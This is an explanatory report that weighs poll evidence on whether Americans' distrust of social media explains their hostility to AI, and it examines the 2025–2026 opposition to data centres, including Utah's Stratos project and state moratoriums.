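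Newness alone can't explain why AI and social media came last. Smartphones spread at about the same time as social media, and Haidt blames the two together for harming teenagers, yet most Americans think well of smartphones.

The resemblance between the two sets of figures doesn't show that the same people hold both opinions. Since 43% and 53% add up to less than 100%, anywhere from none to all of the critics of AI could also be critics of social media. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 23% of people would hold both (43% of 53%). YouGov could work out the true figure from the individual answers, but its published tables only compare groups such as men and women.

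Even if many of the same people distrust both social media and AI, that would not show that the first distrust caused the second. Someone who distrusts big companies, or is pessimistic about the country, may distrust both technologies without comparing them. Distrust of AI could also increase distrust of social media, as when someone tired of fake AI videos on Facebook comes to think worse of Facebook.

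If AI's bad reputation comes from social media, the groups most critical of social media should also be the most critical of AI.

| Group | AI's effects on society negative | Social media's effects on society negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–29 | 40% | 41% |
| Aged 30–44 | 46% | 54% |
| Aged 45–64 | 43% | 57% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 56% |
| Democrats | 48% | 53% |
| Republicans | 39% | 55% |
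| College degree | 46% | 64% |
| No college degree | 42% | 46% |
| Women | 48% | 55% |
| Men | 38% | 50% |
| White | 47% | 58% |
| Hispanic | 35% | 43% |
| Black | 33% | 34% |

These percentages add YouGov's rounded figures for "somewhat" and "very" negative answers, so some may be off by a point. The margin of error is roughly six points for people under 30 and eight for Black respondents.

Race best fits the idea that distrust of social media explains distrust of AI, because White Americans were the most negative about both technologies and Black Americans the least. Education fits poorly, since graduates were 18 points more negative than other people about social media but only four points more negative about AI. Some graduates may judge AI less harshly because they find it useful at work, which would hide part of a real connection between the two attitudes. Party doesn't fit at all. Democrats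 and Republicans had almost the same opinion of social media but differed by nine points on AI, so something other than social media must account for that gap.

People were more positive about the effects on their own lives. Thirty-five per cent said social media had been good for them and 30% said it had been bad. For AI, the figures were 30% and 26%. At least four in ten of those who think social media has damaged society don't report any damage to themselves, so they can't be generalising from it. They may have seen it happen to their children or friends, or read about it. This weakens the idea that Americans distrust AI because social media hurt them personally, but it is less of a problem for the idea that they have absorbed a story about social media and now apply it to AI.

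### What researchers have measured

A researcher could test the connection between distrust of social media and distrust of AI by asking the same people about both, then comparing the views on AI of people who are similar in age, party and education but disagree about social media. A better test would be an experiment in which a pollster reminds a random half of the sample of what Instagram did to some teenagers before asking everyone about AI. If that half were more hostile to AI, the result would show that the comparison with social media can persuade people, but not how many had already made it themselves.

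Studies that test whether distrust of social media explains distrust of AI are hard to find. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine who supports slowing AI down or banning some advanced forms of it. The possible influences it examines include trust in AI companies and in the government, perceived risk, politics, income, and how often people come across AI, but not opinion of social media.

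Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, link Americans' concern about AI to gender, trust in science, and whether people had used a program like ChatGPT. They also link it to belief in the precautionary principle, roughly the view that society should hold back a new technology until there is good reason to think it safe. Murthy and Haidt argue for much the same approach to social media. Social media may have made some Americans more cautious, but others will have learned caution from medicines or pesticides.

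*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) comes closest to testing whether distrust of social media explains distrust of AI. It reports a December 2025 survey in which 2,002 UK adults rated how far they trusted information from several sources, including chatbots and social media. They trusted chatbots more than social media. The paper's regressions relate trust in chatbots to demographic traits, not to trust in social media, but the anonymised answers are public, so anyone could run that analysis. It would cover only trust in information, which is a small part of what people hold against social media. The sample was also unusually familiar with AI, since 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

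John Gerzema, chief executive of the Harris Poll, told the news service TND that social media companies are building AI on top of platforms Americans already distrust (*Americans grow wary of AI in social media, express deepening distrust*). In his firm's research with Axios, Meta, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance had lower trust scores than OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. These scores would fit a public that extends its distrust of Facebook to Meta's chatbot but judges OpenAI separately. Whittaker reports that in Third Way's July survey, 20% had a favourable view of social media companies and 31% had one of AI, which is also consistent with this explanation.

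### Other explanations and what they predict

Americans have many other reasons to dislike AI. Each is a rough guide to which people should be most hostile to it, though some are of little help.

| Reason for hostility | Age | Party | Use of AI | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust of social media | Over-30s | Both alike | People sour on AI as they use it more | Where people want stricter social media rules |
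| Fear for jobs | People starting careers | Both alike | Workers whose tasks AI can do | Where people expect AI to hurt the economy |
| AI imposed by employers and products | Working-age adults | Both alike | People who use it because they must | Where AI is hardest to avoid |
| Higher prices | No clear difference | Both alike | No clear difference | Where data centres raise bills |
| Concentrated wealth | No clear difference | Democrats | No clear difference | Where people distrust big technology companies |
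| Warnings of extinction | No clear difference | Democrats, since Trump dismissed the warnings | People who know most about AI | Where the warnings get most attention |

### Jobs and the young

Fear for jobs has grown quickly. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found a smaller rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026)).

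Attitudes toward AI worsened most clearly among young adults. Over two years, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026). Pew also found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55% over the same period. Gallup (2026) likewise found that attitudes had worsened most among young adults, and in the Ipsos survey 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Graduating students also booed speakers who praised AI, though a few ceremonies can't show what young adults in general think.

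Distrust of social media doesn't easily explain why under-30s turned against AI. They were the age group most forgiving of social media in YouGov's survey, and they had been using it for years before their opinion of AI changed. Pessimism about work fits the timing better, because it rose among them just as they turned against AI, though that doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

YouGov's own figures seem to conflict with this, since under-30s were no more negative about AI than older people. One reason may be that YouGov asked about AI's effects so far. When Pew asked in the same month about the next 20 years, 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Young people worried mostly about their careers would answer this way. The samples could also explain the result, because YouGov surveys volunteers, and young volunteers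 can be unreliable. Roser mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% on its randomly recruited panel.

Polls differ on whether young people are the most worried about jobs. In Quinnipiac's telephone survey, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected fewer jobs, more than in any older generation. In Pew's survey, young people were level with those aged 30 to 64. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. It is therefore clearer that worry has risen among young people than that they are the most worried age group.

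People don't seem to be thinking mainly of their own jobs, either. Only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, though that was up from 21%. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall (71% and 73%), even though AI currently does far more office work than manual work. As with social media, people are more pessimistic about everyone else's future than about their own, and some of that pessimism may come from the news.

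### Employers, prices and wealth

Many people encounter AI without seeking it out. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than used chatbots. Thirty-eight per cent of employed adults used chatbots for work, but Pew didn't report how many had a choice. Quinnipiac found that 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, and that 80% would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Many people may distrust AI because they resent having it imposed on them, but pollsters would need to separate those who chose AI from those whose employer chose it for them to measure this.

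The evidence that electricity prices explain hostility to AI in general is fairly thin. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). But if bills were behind the general hostility, poorer households should be much more hostile than richer ones. In Quinnipiac's survey, 40% of people with household incomes under $50,000 were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of those with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. The figure fell only above $200,000, to 31%. Electricity costs have more to do with opposition to data centres than with hostility to AI in general.

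Concern about inequality also has little to do with income. In the Ipsos survey, 54% saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, including 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. ABC News reported similar majorities at every income level. People who worry that AI will make a few men very rich are mostly expressing a political view rather than complaining about their own finances.

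That makes this a good candidate to explain the growing gap between the parties. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level (Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025)). By June 2026, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans. Confidence in the government followed the same pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

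The Washington Times (2026) notes that the parties' opinions of AI companies diverged under a new administration that favoured AI and deregulation. Partisans tend to trust an industry less when the other side embraces it. Views of social media may also have contributed, since Democrats had already become more negative about it between 2020 and 2024 while Republicans became less so. A Democrat who dislikes Mark Zuckerberg's politics can distrust both Instagram and Meta's chatbot because of them. Distrust of social media and distrust of rich technology companies overlap, and no poll has separated them. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, only 5% said that people and organisations who represent their interests are leading AI's development.

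### Warnings of extinction

Some of the people building AI say it might be catastrophic, which sets it apart from social media. Technology leaders' warnings and calls to slow AI down drew wide attention in the autumn of 2026. ABC News reported that Trump called such warnings a "hoax", then met AI executives at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

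In February, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that any technology would end the human race. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Roser. The September question was easier to agree with because it asked only whether AI "could potentially" be a threat, so the 32-point difference doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Surveys that asked how likely extinction was found smaller shares and a smaller change. In Jain's survey in May and June, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In October, 33% of adults told Ipsos there was a high risk of it.

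More people may have become seriously alarmed about AI in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. But opinion on the pace of AI barely changed. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in October 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it.

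The autumn's warnings also came too late to create the hostile majority, which Pew had found three years earlier. General publicity about AI may have done more to turn people against it. Swiss researchers surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a similar number in the summer of 2023, after it. They asked about AI's role in decisions in seven situations, and the share of answers rejecting AI as "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30% (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*). In the same years, AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled.

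Social media alone doesn't easily explain a jump like this. Swiss people had been using it for more than a decade, and 64% of Americans thought it had a mostly negative effect in both 2020 and 2024, while concern about AI rose sharply between those years. Steady distrust of social media could still have caused the rise if ChatGPT gave people something new to apply it to, which is roughly what Harris and Raskin were urging them to do in 2023.

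### People who use AI, and other countries

So far, AI's heaviest users tend to view it favourably. If AI were following the course that critics of social media describe, they might be the first to regret using it. In Third Way's survey, 55% of daily users had a favourable view of AI and 30% an unfavourable one, compared with 31% and 51% of voters as a whole. Nearly three-quarters of people who didn't use AI thought it would be bad for society.

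This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, since people who dislike it have reason to avoid it. It also doesn't refute Harris and Raskin's warning that social media's harms became clear only after everybody depended on it. Knowing more about AI doesn't always reassure people, either. In Quinnipiac's survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very excited about it than those who said they knew hardly anything (12% against 3%), but they were also more likely to be very concerned (50% against 31%). Their greater concern would make sense if the warnings had reached the people who follow AI most closely.

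Only 3% of daily AI users told Third Way that AI needed no regulation, compared with 6% of non-users. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of hostility to AI. It may also be the attitude that memories of social media influence most, because someone can enjoy ChatGPT and still think that governments left Facebook alone for too long. Parents similarly told pollsters that they saw much less harm in AI than in social media but wanted nearly as much extra protection from AI.

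The best evidence for a connection with social media comes from other countries. English, Posthofen and colleagues surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries for YouGov, mostly in September and December 2025. The table gives the share who were positive about AI's effects minus the share who were negative.

| Country | AI's effect on society | AI's effect on economic growth | Want stricter social media rules |
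| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | −23 | −10 | 61% |
| United States | −23 | −6 | 48% |
| France | −13 | −14 | 63% |
| Australia | −10 | −2 | 47% |
| Poland | +1 | +10 | 27% |
| Romania | +17 | +12 | 27% |

In the four countries where people thought AI was bad for society, support for stricter social media rules was also much higher than in Poland and Romania. But opinions about the economy divide the countries in the same way, so fear for jobs and incomes could explain the distrust of AI just as well. Six countries are too few to separate the two explanations, and they differ in many other respects, including how strict their social media rules already are.

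How much people use AI explains less of their distrust of it than distrust of social media does. Thirty-seven per cent of Americans and 35% of Romanians used AI at least weekly in their personal lives, yet the two publics held opposite views of its effect on society.

Spain does not fit well with the idea that distrust of social media leads to distrust of AI. Spaniards were the most favourable to AI of any public in the study, with 37% positive and 20% negative. They were also the strongest supporters of a ban on political advertising on social media, by a margin of 43 points. Political advertising is only one complaint about social media, but it does not seem to have turned Spaniards against AI. Still, 73% of them preferred effective regulation even if it slowed AI down, slightly more than the 71% of Americans who did.

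## Opposition to data centres, 2025–2026

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can refuse to use it but has no say in whether OpenAI releases the next version. A company that wants to build a data centre, however, usually needs permission from local officials, who need residents' votes. Americans never had this kind of power over social media, because Facebook could sign up a town's teenagers without the town council's permission.

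### How a data centre gets approved

Procedures vary between states, but a developer generally needs five things:

| What the developer needs | Who usually decides | What opponents can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | Its owners | Persuade them not to sell |
| Zoning that allows a data centre | City council or county commission | Speak at hearings, sue, vote members out, sometimes force a referendum |
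| Electricity | The utility, supervised by state regulators | Object when regulators consider new power plants, lines or prices |
| Water | A state water office or local supplier | Contest the permit |
| Tax terms | State, county or city government | Lobby against tax breaks |

Residents tend to have most influence over zoning, the rules on what can be built on a piece of land. Rural land is often zoned for farming, so a developer has to ask local politicians, who each represent few voters, for a change or an exception. Cities also use zoning powers. Cleveland rejected a permit for a data centre on a 35-acre lot, and its mayor said he was echoing voters' worries, according to the energy news site Heatmap.

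Opponents who lose zoning disputes can fight data centres in other ways. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building, arguing that officials had ignored public notice rules. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, also reports that some governors have halted their states' sales tax exemptions for new data centres.

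Counties that refuse data centres can affect where companies build AI, but only indirectly what they build. A refusal does not change how a chatbot answers a lonely 14-year-old, and the company can try the next county. But if enough counties refuse, AI companies will have less computing power and may have to pay more for it.

### What the polls show

Gallup first asked about data centres in March 2026, using the same wording as its older question on nuclear power. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of American adults opposed building one locally, and 48% strongly opposed it. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

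*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's research arm, found a larger change over a longer period. In August 2025, 42% opposed a local data centre and 43% supported one, according to Common Dreams. A year later, 75% were opposed.

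| Survey in 2026 | Oppose | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, March | 71% | About a quarter |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 14% |
| Public First, August | 46% | 26% |

As in the polls on AI in general, the levels of opposition differ partly because some pollsters offered a middle answer, which a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose. The rises are better evidence than any single level because each pollster compared its own surveys.

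Opposition crosses party lines but is strongest among Democrats. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents, 43 among Republicans and 63 among rural voters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Rural opinion matters because two-thirds of planned data centres are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas, according to Pew findings cited in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

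Annenberg found that opposition was highest among people under 30 (70%) and lowest among those 65 and over (57%), but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. If Annenberg is right, young adults turned against data centres and AI at about the same time.

### How many projects residents have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Politicians and journalists quote this figure most, and the report says it roughly matched the whole of 2025. 10a Labs, an AI research firm, runs the tracker, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. The tracker's free summary doesn't explain how it decides that residents, rather than something else, held a project up. The project-level data are in a paid report.

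"Blocked or delayed" is a broad category. Heatmap counted roughly 25 data centres cancelled because of local opposition in the same quarter, a third of Data Center Watch's number. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that in February the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database, and that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had run late. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks industrial construction, attributes delays mostly to supply chain shortages. A count of successful protests could easily include a data centre that faced local opposition but was late because it was waiting for transformers.

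The $130 billion is also much less than the industry's planned spending. Levy reports that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 alone. Opponents have stopped particular projects, but the overall boom has continued.

Opponents of data centres have become much better organised. Fortune (2026) reported that Data Center Watch counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states by the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier. In July, after protests and lawsuits, Quality Technology Services abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia that had been years in planning. By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centres.

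### Are people really objecting to AI?

Many commentators think people oppose data centres partly because they have no direct way to oppose AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that a handful of executives made decisions about social media that affected everyone else, that the same companies are now making the rules for AI, and that a data centre is the most visible thing a citizen can object to. It also quotes a version of Harris and Raskin's "first contact" argument.

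When pollsters simply ask opponents of data centres for their reasons, AI comes well down the list. In April, half of the opponents on Gallup's web panel mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth were worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, a similar share about bills and other costs, and 16% mentioned pollution. Most of the rest gave reasons to do with AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, reports that in a June survey of 3,200 adults, the most common words among opponents were "water", "resources" and "environment".

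But opponents may leave AI out of their objections for tactical reasons. A county commission can usually reject a building because of its water use or noise, but would be on weak legal ground if it did so because ChatGPT is bad for society, so opponents have reason to focus on water at hearings. When the Virginia researchers listed five considerations, including "AI development", and asked which had influenced people, close to 80% said all five had. That result probably overstates the influence of AI, since it is easy to agree that something on a list mattered.

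Experiments avoid some of this difficulty because they don't rely on people to explain themselves. The National Security Institute in Virginia asked randomly chosen groups about either data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants or landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but, with data centres, were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

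ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a Public First poll of 2,007 adults in which support for building more data centres in America also depended on their purpose. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points when the centres were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opponents led by two points when they were for training AI models, even though the buildings would look much the same to a neighbour. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centres power the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth, streaming and social media, without mentioning AI. Of these voters, 49% favoured one in their own community and 40% opposed it. The description was flattering, so the omission of AI can't explain the whole result, but many respondents favoured a data centre even after hearing that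 it served social media.

The Annenberg survey is the best evidence against a simple version of the proxy explanation. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country showed no real change (42% to 39%), so a growing dislike of AI can't have produced the rise. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%). Since 61% of Americans opposed a local data centre and only 39% expected AI to harm the country, at least 22% of Americans, more than a third of the opponents, were opposed without expecting AI to do the country harm overall.

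The role of distance is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents lived near a data centre, and Pew found that living near one makes little difference to people's views. If people feel the same wherever they live, noise and traffic can't be the main cause of opposition. But higher electricity bills would affect all of a utility's customers, and people anywhere can read about a dry well in Georgia.

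Third Way's July poll shows how easily a pollster can join the subjects of data centres and AI. In it, 65% of voters favoured pausing construction until there are rules for AI, and 62% agreed that data centres should be harder to build because they strain supplies and raise costs. Most voters accepted each reason when it was included in the question. Whittaker adds that the pause was among the three least popular policies in the poll despite its majority, and that worries about data centres ranked in the bottom half of voters' concerns, below scams, the misuse of data and online predators.

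Only a modest form of the proxy explanation remains plausible. Hostility to AI probably makes data centres less popular than other large buildings with similar drawbacks, but most opponents have reasons that would also apply to a factory that used a lot of water, and those reasons seem to have become more common in 2026.

### Children and social media in the campaigns

Opponents of data centres rarely mention fears about social media or children, which suggests that these fears are not behind the opposition. Neither subject appears among the main reasons Gallup reports or the most common words the Virginia institute reports. Systematic counts of arguments at hearings and in petitions are hard to find, so it isn't possible to give a percentage, but the arguments that journalists and campaigners have recorded are overwhelmingly about water, power, pollution, land and who gets to decide.

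At an August rally in Philadelphia, protester Sharmin Hossain held a sign reading "Dump Big Tech". The slogan could also be used against Instagram, but the reasons she gave, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, were climate change, water, electricity prices and surveillance by "unaccountable tech companies".

Opponents do care about children. Of 13 areas, Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have the worst effects on privacy and the second-worst on children's safety online, and online predators were the top concern in Third Way's poll. These fears would give an organiser a powerful argument for rousing a county. Perhaps few use it because moving a data centre to another state wouldn't protect children from chatbots.

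### Claims of foreign influence

Groups that support the AI industry say that social media accounts linked to China are trying to turn Americans against data centres. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* describes some of their examples. In May 2026 an account based in South Asia posted that billionaires were building data centres everywhere while "laying off thousands of workers". Another, based in Africa, described failing water pressure near a Meta data centre in Georgia. Two Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", posted repeatedly against data centres in those states. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who is backing a project in Utah, has also accused China of stirring up opposition.

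The Bangladeshi pages certainly use false identities, but neither they nor the other examples establish a link to the Chinese government. People abroad also run pages like these to earn money from American readers. The Georgia post drew on reporting in the New York Times. The groups admit they can't say how much of the material comes from China or its proxies.

The timing of the posts doesn't establish whether foreign accounts drove the opposition. Gallup found 71% opposed in March, two months before the sample posts, but opposition in Annenberg's survey rose during the months when the posts appeared. Foreign accounts may have added to the criticism, but they would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive to produce majority opposition in both parties. Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia, told Axios she knew the opposition was organic because people all over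 the country were asking her for help.

### Utah and the Stratos project

Utah is a good place to look for a connection between social media and data centres, because the same politicians dealt with both. In 2023 the state passed the country's first state laws requiring parents' permission for minors to use social media apps (Fortune, 2025). Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, has called social media a "cancer". In December 2025 he offered Utah's laws on social media, AI bot disclosure and data ownership as a template for regulating AI, and wanted governments to step in when companies aim sexualised chatbots or addictive companion apps at teenagers (Deseret News, 2025).

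A few months later he was defending one of the largest data centre proposals in the country. O'Leary's Stratos project had a 40,000-acre site in Box Elder County, in north-west Utah, and plans for nine gigawatts of power, about double what the whole state uses. The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body with an unelected board, had more say than the county. It created the project area and set its tax terms. County commissioners say they first heard of the plan on 25 March 2026, according to a timeline by FOX 13. They held their first public meeting on it on 22 April and consented in May, while hundreds protested.

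On 11 May the journalist McKay Coppins asked Cox how he could support this while attacking social media companies and unregulated AI. In *Cox talks data center — and says he’s not running for president*, McKellar (2026) reports that Cox said AI might help cure cancer or save the Great Salt Lake, that the United States must not fall behind China, and that "you don't stop the bad pieces of social media or artificial intelligence" by refusing a data centre, because somebody would build it elsewhere. When Coppins said that ordinary people felt those in charge had forced the technology on them, Cox replied that he shared the feeling and would "jettison every social media company into the sun" if he could.

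Cox's position is coherent, since one can want strict rules for what a chatbot says to children and also want data centres in Utah. But it did little to calm the opposition, which was mostly about water, energy and the shrinking lake. By then he was promising to begin with 1.5 gigawatts on 1,000 acres. Later that month he issued an executive order on water, air quality and electricity rates, in which he called such concerns "legitimate" (KUER's *Read Gov. Cox’s exec order for higher Utah data center development standards* (2026)).

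Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate, was in more trouble because he chaired MIDA. On 1 June he called for a 75% cut in the project area, and three days later his office announced that O'Leary had agreed (Utah Senate). On 23 June he lost the Republican primary to Stephanie Hollist, a lawyer who had never held office. He was the first sitting senate president or house speaker in modern Utah history to lose a primary. Two Box Elder commissioners who had voted for the project, Boyd Bingham and Lee Perry, also lost that day.

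### What the project caused

Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, said in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) that without Stratos the race "almost certainly would have been an uncompetitive primary". This may be a slight overstatement, because Hollist was running before the controversy began, and Adams got just 55% of the delegates' votes at the party convention in April, when the public was only starting to hear about the project.

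He had also faced criticism over a change to the criminal law inspired by a case involving a member of his family. KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* reports that voters were angry with the legislature over redistricting and public unions. In a 2024 survey, 71% of Utahns agreed that politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the will of the people. A libertarian group, Make Liberty Win, spent $100,000 on mailers, calls and texts against him.

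The campaign material provides some evidence of which grievances mattered. Make Liberty Win's mailers used AI-generated pictures of Adams as a pickpocket, a magician and a clown, and accused him of serving himself and corporations. One showed him hovering over a child watching television, but Deseret News (2026) describes the mailers as attacks on his character with little about policy. Left-wing volunteers handwrote postcards urging voters to remove him for his part in the data centre. Hollist ran on listening to voters.

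Her consultant, Mason Hughes, told the Salt Lake Tribune that the project changed what voters asked about her (*Utah voters have felt ignored for years*, 2026). Before it became news, they wanted to know what kind of Republican she was. Afterwards, he said, they mainly wanted to know whether she was corrupt, because they had concluded that Adams was. Adams denied that any donation was connected with the project. Hughes worked for the winning side, but his account is consistent with where the voters live. Adams's district is in Davis and Morgan counties, so the people who voted him out would not have lived beside the data centre. Some feared for the lake, and many seem to have taken the project as proof of what they already suspected about him.

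Adams was already vulnerable, and he probably lost his seat because of the project. Nobody can be sure without a survey of voters, and the experts explained the result only in hindsight. Taylor Morgan, the consultant reporters quoted most, had expected Adams to win narrowly.

The link is more direct in Box Elder County. Perry told Utah News Dispatch (*Unpacking Utah's primary upsets*, 2026) that his race came down to the data centre, which the state had "crammed down our throat". But his opponent won less than 54% of the vote, and Bingham's opponent, Vance Smith, won less than 52%. Smith thought some people were simply ready for a change.

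Elsewhere in the state, a Millard County commissioner who had backed two data centres lost heavily, while an Iron County commissioner who had endorsed another narrowly won, though his opponent had not clearly opposed it (Axios Salt Lake City (2026)).

Child safety did feature in a different race. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who works on AI rules for children, to drop an AI transparency bill, and he later beat a sitting senator (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). He said he heard most about affordability, growth and protecting children online. Morgan attributed the win to Fiefia's hard work. Even so, the result suggests that Utah Republicans could care about children and chatbots in one district and a data centre in the next without treating these as a single cause.

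A complaint about consent links the two. Coppins questioned Cox in almost the same words that Perry used to complain about the state. Parents say that technology companies put social media into their children's lives without asking, and people in Box Elder County say much the same of Stratos.

Residents of Box Elder County petitioned for a referendum on the commissioners' resolutions, but the county attorney refused. Utah law allows referendums only on legislative acts, which create general rules, and he did not think the resolutions were legislative (Daily Herald). The residents appealed, and in September the case was before a state judge. Banta (2026) explains in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* that the case also depends on whether the county's consent is "irrevocable". In a separate suit, Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against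 MIDA* (2026) argues that the state constitution doesn't allow an unelected body to hold such powers.

The project has not been cancelled. In July, MIDA said it had paused its own work, while O'Leary said his company was going "full steam ahead" with the design (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Designing the Box Elder County data center is ‘full steam ahead’*, 2026). By the autumn, there were three lawsuits and the plans were moving forward quietly (KSL, *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*). Two new commissioners won their seats in November (Marchant, *After data center controversy, the Box Elder County Commission gets two new*, 2026). The county has banned large data centres and set guidelines for smaller ones (KSL, *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*). These rules may not apply to Stratos, since MIDA claims control over land use in the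 project area.

### Moratoriums

A moratorium is a temporary halt on building or permitting data centres. It appeals to politicians who don't want to oppose AI outright, because it lets them ask for time to work out who pays for the power and where the water comes from.

| Where | Measure | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Halt on large data centres for up to a year | Began on 14 July 2026 |
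| Maine | Statewide moratorium | The governor vetoed it |
| 13 other states | Bills to ban or delay construction | Six had failed by July 2026 |
| Congress | National moratorium | No law passed |
| Counties and municipalities | Restrictions and bans, some of them permanent | More than 530 by August 2026 |

New York was the first state to halt data centre permits, according to S&P Global. Its legislature passed a one-year ban on permits in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then ordered a halt herself. Annenberg says Texas paused permits too, but Levy describes a milder response, in which Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make sure data centres weren't raising Texans' electricity bills and promised tougher laws in 2027, including an end to a tax break worth over $1 billion a year.

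In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, called for a national moratorium on data centres. It has little chance while Trump is president. Trump has said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data centre, though he conceded that they need "a little public relations help".

Local bans are the most common and the easiest to avoid. If one county refuses, a developer can look for another with land and a power line, as Cox said. A statewide halt is harder to avoid, but New York's lasts a year at most, less time than it takes to plan and build a large data centre.

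### The case for building, and who pays for the power

Supporters mostly cite economic benefits. In Gallup's survey, 55% of those who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that more Americans thought data centres were good for local jobs and tax revenue than thought they were bad. Levy reports that construction unions have become the industry's most useful allies, because their members attend council meetings and answer complaints in a way that executives rarely do. The jobs argument is strongest during construction, since a finished data centre needs far fewer people.

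There is also a national argument for data centres. Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), says they are to AI "what highways were to the automobile", and that a country can't lead in AI while refusing to have them. That is hard to dispute at the national level, but it isn't a reason for any particular county to supply the land and water. In ITIF's own poll, 49% of respondents said they would rather leave nearby land with no other use empty, while 33% would accept a data centre there.

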